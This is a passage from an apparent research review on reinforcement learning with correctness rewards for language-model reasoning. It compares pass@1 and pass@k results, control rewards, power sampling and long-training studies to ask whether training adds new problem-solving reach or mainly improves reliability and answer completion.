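Shao and colleagues found that, before reward training, the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a benchmark problem, which suggests it was using a strategy rather than recalling the answer. To show where the gain from training comes from, they would need to repeat this test on many problems after training. Another test would be to apply format and random rewards to a model whose pretraining data excludes the benchmarks. Any gain there couldn't come from recalling the test problems.

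## What has a correctness reward done that the controls have not?

Pass@1 can rise through better reliability, when a model more often gives correct answers it used to find only occasionally, or through greater reach, when it finds correct answers it could not find before.

Majority-vote and confidence rewards work with answers the model already gives, so a clear gain in reach would be good evidence that a correctness reward can do something those rewards can't. Even without such a gain, the answer key could still be useful, because the model may need it to learn which of its existing answers to prefer.

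### Do base models catch up with enough attempts?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their correctness-trained versions, using up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

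They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The loss at step 150 was only about seven problems, and three of the five other algorithms tested ended level with the base model or slightly above it. So in this experiment, the narrowing was negligible early on and grew with training.

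Getting the base model's 69.1% in practice would require the answer key, to pick the right answer out of 256 samples. The rise in pass@1 is therefore useful even if every trained answer was already among the base model's samples. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms but no control rewards, so their results don't show how much of that rise needed the key. Some of it probably came without the key's help, since they note that the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

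### Lucky guesses and longer training

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k on AIME can therefore include a lot of luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) answers this with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. The paper argues that correctness training promotes sound reasoning and that ordinary pass@k hides this. The objection is fair, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems that the model could guess, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had valid reasoning on five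 of the six they could judge, and the trained model on four of six.

The argument for CoT-Pass@K rests on comparing trained models with base models, not with control runs. Measuring CoT-Pass@K on models trained with format or majority-vote rewards would show whether the improvement in reasoning depends on the answer key.

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that much longer training does expand what a model can solve. They too compare the trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained on a control reward. A later version, ProRL v2, was trained for 3,000 steps, nearly seven times as many as in the table above, and is one of the models in the most detailed study of reach so far.

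### Finishing, reliability and reach

That study, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), is by an independent researcher. It compared 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model attempted physics and mathematics problems eight times under several token limits.

If a model finishes a share $f$ of its answers within the limit, and a share $a$ of the finished ones are right, it scores $fa$. Training changes this from $f_0a_0$ to $f_1a_1$, and the change splits into two parts:

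$$f_1a_1 - f_0a_0 = (f_1-f_0)\,a_1 + f_0\,(a_1-a_0)$$

Suppose a model goes from finishing 60% of its answers, with 70% of those right, to finishing 90%, with 75% right. Its score rises from 42% to 67.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for $0.3 \times 0.75$, or 22.5 points of the gain, and getting more of the finished answers right accounts for $0.6 \times 0.05$, or 3 points.

Yang measures reach separately, on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on these problems minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong. The subtraction is needed because eight attempts can easily miss a solvable problem. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 17% of the time.

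The next table gives average changes in points, with each model tested at the token limit used in its own training. The mathematics rows measure reliability only on problems that both models finish.

| Test and starting model | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, four models that started out often hitting the limit | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Physics, the other 16 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| Competition mathematics, started below 90% finished | +4.5 | +3.5 |
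| Competition mathematics, started at 90% or more | −1.1 | +8.1 |

Reach added 0.3 points on average in physics and at most 2.1 on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further sampling and reading, Yang judged five to be real differences in physics.

At tighter limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Much of that gain disappears when the starting model is given more tokens. On problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000 limit, increasing the limit to 64,000 raised the starting models' score from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%.

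ProRL v2 produced two of the five real physics wins, which gives some support for long training. But its average gain in physics came from finishing its answers, and among the models with a stated training length, those trained for more steps had hardly any more reach.

These reach figures are probably a little low, because a problem can't count as newly reached if the starting model left any of its eight attempts unfinished. Counting such problems would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The main physics set may also understate reach because it contains only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model sometimes solved, although reach stayed below 2 points on a harder set without this filter. The reliability figures may be somewhat high, because in 12 of the 40 cases Yang examined, the trained model's advantage came only from the form of the answer or how it was graded.

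A format reward can teach a model to finish its answers, so reliability is where a correctness reward has the most room to help. Yang has no models trained on control rewards to compare, but Xin and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are consistent with this. The correctness reward improved the accuracy of well-formed answers much more than the format reward did.

### Can pass@1 and pass@k rise together?

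In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning to these copies, either directly or after supervised training on written solutions.

Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the supervised stage, not to reinforcement learning.

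This conflicts with the Omni-MATH result, where pass@256 fell even though training started directly from a base model. The number of attempts may explain part of the conflict, because a base model can be behind at 32 attempts but ahead at 256. Qwen's pretraining may also have included enough worked solutions to act like a supervised stage.

Some of the gain in the small model may come from format. The reward included a formatting term, and the untrained copies saw eight worked examples in the prompt while the trained ones saw none. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported scores leave those out. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the pretraining. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with a control reward, so we can't yet attribute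 the rise in pass@32 to correctness.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain assumptions a gain in pass@1 must cost something at large $k$. The proof treats a model as a fixed set of strategies shared by all problems. If the model uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, the chance of solving the problem is

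$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

Training changes only the weights. After training for time $\tau$, strategy $j$'s weight is proportional to $w_j e^{\tau f_j}$, where $w_j$ is its initial weight and $f_j$ is its average success over all problems.

Suppose strategy A always solves the same nine problems out of ten, and strategy B always solves only the tenth. If the model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, pass@1 is 74% and pass@16 is 99.7%. If training changes those shares to 99% and 1%, pass@1 rises to 89.2%, but pass@16 falls to 91.5% because the model rarely tries B.

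The first assumption is that, for each strategy, there are some problems that only it can solve. Any gain in pass@1 then makes at least one problem harder for the model. The second assumption is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Together, the two assumptions imply that the base model overtakes the trained one at some $k$. Without the first, one strategy may be best on every problem, and using it more would make no problem harder.

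Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve, but Liu's proof assumes this, because the model in it can't learn a new strategy or get better at an old one. The theorem describes what happens if training only reweights existing strategies. It doesn't establish whether training does more than that, and Liu trained no language model. In published results for Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model's lead on Omni-MATH shrank from 14.9 points at one attempt to −0.8 at 256, as the theory predicts, but on MATH-500 the base model had not caught up by 256. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only run also raised pass@1 on MATH with no loss at 256 attempts.

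### A control with no training

If training mostly makes a model's likely responses even more likely, sampling differently from the base model might produce the same gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without a reward, an answer key or any change to the weights. Their *power sampling* draws whole responses with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for the response and $\alpha = 4$. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

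Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time, while power sampling accounts for the full responses each token can lead to. Suppose a response can open with word A, which leads to a single solution with probability 0.44, or with word B, which leads to two solutions with probability 0.28 each. With $\alpha = 2$, power sampling gives A a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$ and B a weight of $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$, so it opens with A 55% of the time. The matching low temperature squares the total probability of each word, giving 0.194 for A and $0.56^2 = 0.314$ for B, so it opens with A only 38% of the time.

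Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible response. Karan and Du instead write a draft, pick a random position, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the rewrite. If $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$, they accept with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The sampling method builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites per block. On MATH-500 this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

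| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from correctness training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67% and 54%. The Phi result is weak evidence about correctness rewards in general, because training barely improved that model. Unlike correctness training, power sampling also kept the base model's pass@k at large $k$.

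The result looks weaker on newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied power sampling to two Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.2-3B. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, or 18% to 27% of the roughly 13 points gained from correctness training. Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably explains part of the weaker result, because the starting score already included some of the easy gain.

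Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled. Like some confidence rewards, power sampling can favor repetitive text.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that produced the training gain. They generated each response with Qwen3-4B-Base but inserted the correctness-trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%.

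Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2% and produced about a third of the full gain. Once the word is known, getting that third requires no answer key. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the rest. The base model reached only 14.7% when it used its own most likely tokens at the positions where the two models' choices differed, so choosing tokens more decisively was not enough either.

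The remaining gain therefore depends on particular choices that the trained model learned. This is good evidence that sharpening the base model can't replace correctness training on hard problems, but it doesn't show that only a correctness reward could teach them. Repeating the experiment with tokens from a format-trained or majority-trained model would test that.

### An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts

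*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. It uses families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model never solves in a large number of attempts. During training, the reward stays near zero for a long time, then accuracy climbs abruptly to nearly 100%. The main comparison is again with the starting model rather than a control reward, but there are good reasons to expect agreement and confidence rewards to fail on these problems.

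Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples groups of 8. The chance that a group contains a right answer is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 1 in 125. In the other 124 groups, a correctness reward gives every response 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Suppose also that in the group with the right answer, five of the other seven responses share a wrong answer.

| Rollouts | Advantage under correctness | Advantage under majority vote |
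|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +2.65 | −1.29 |
| 5 with the same wrong answer | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| 2 wrong in other ways | −0.38 | −1.29 |

The correctness reward reinforces the right answer the first time it appears, while the majority-vote reward penalizes it and has probably made the popular wrong answer more common over the previous 124 groups. To win a vote outright, the right answer must appear at least twice in one group, which happens about once in 36,000 groups, and even then it must appear more often than any other answer.

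A confidence reward could favor a rare answer if the model takes an unlikely first step and then writes the rest with great confidence. But it would do the same for a rare wrong answer, so it doesn't reliably preserve rare correct ones.

The wait for a first success also helps explain why accuracy might climb so suddenly. If each success doubled the model's success rate, the second success would take about 63 more groups, the third about 31, and so on. Half of the total time would pass before the first success. The doubling is only an illustration, but any process in which success makes further success more likely will start slowly and then speed up.

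A correctness reward can't help if the right answer never appears. But failing every attempt doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all of 128 attempts 88% of the time.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems and found that the reward raised reliability on problems where the model had already produced a right answer. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but had no effect on 293 others. Giving the model hints or a teacher's solutions during training did not produce a clear further gain on new problems. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they can't rule out wider benefits from longer training.

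Most control experiments are also too small and short to test for rare successes. They mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, Xin and colleagues for 100, Zhao and colleagues for 58 and Gao and colleagues for 10. Even with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on every problem, Shao and colleagues' 307,000 rollouts would have contained only about 300 right answers.

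The correctness reward clearly outperformed the controls in Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs and in the arithmetic test in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, but neither experiment selected problems that the model almost never solved. Separate runs on the *RL Grokking Recipe* problems, one with a correctness reward and one with a majority-vote reward, for the same number of steps, would compare the two rewards where the difference should be largest.
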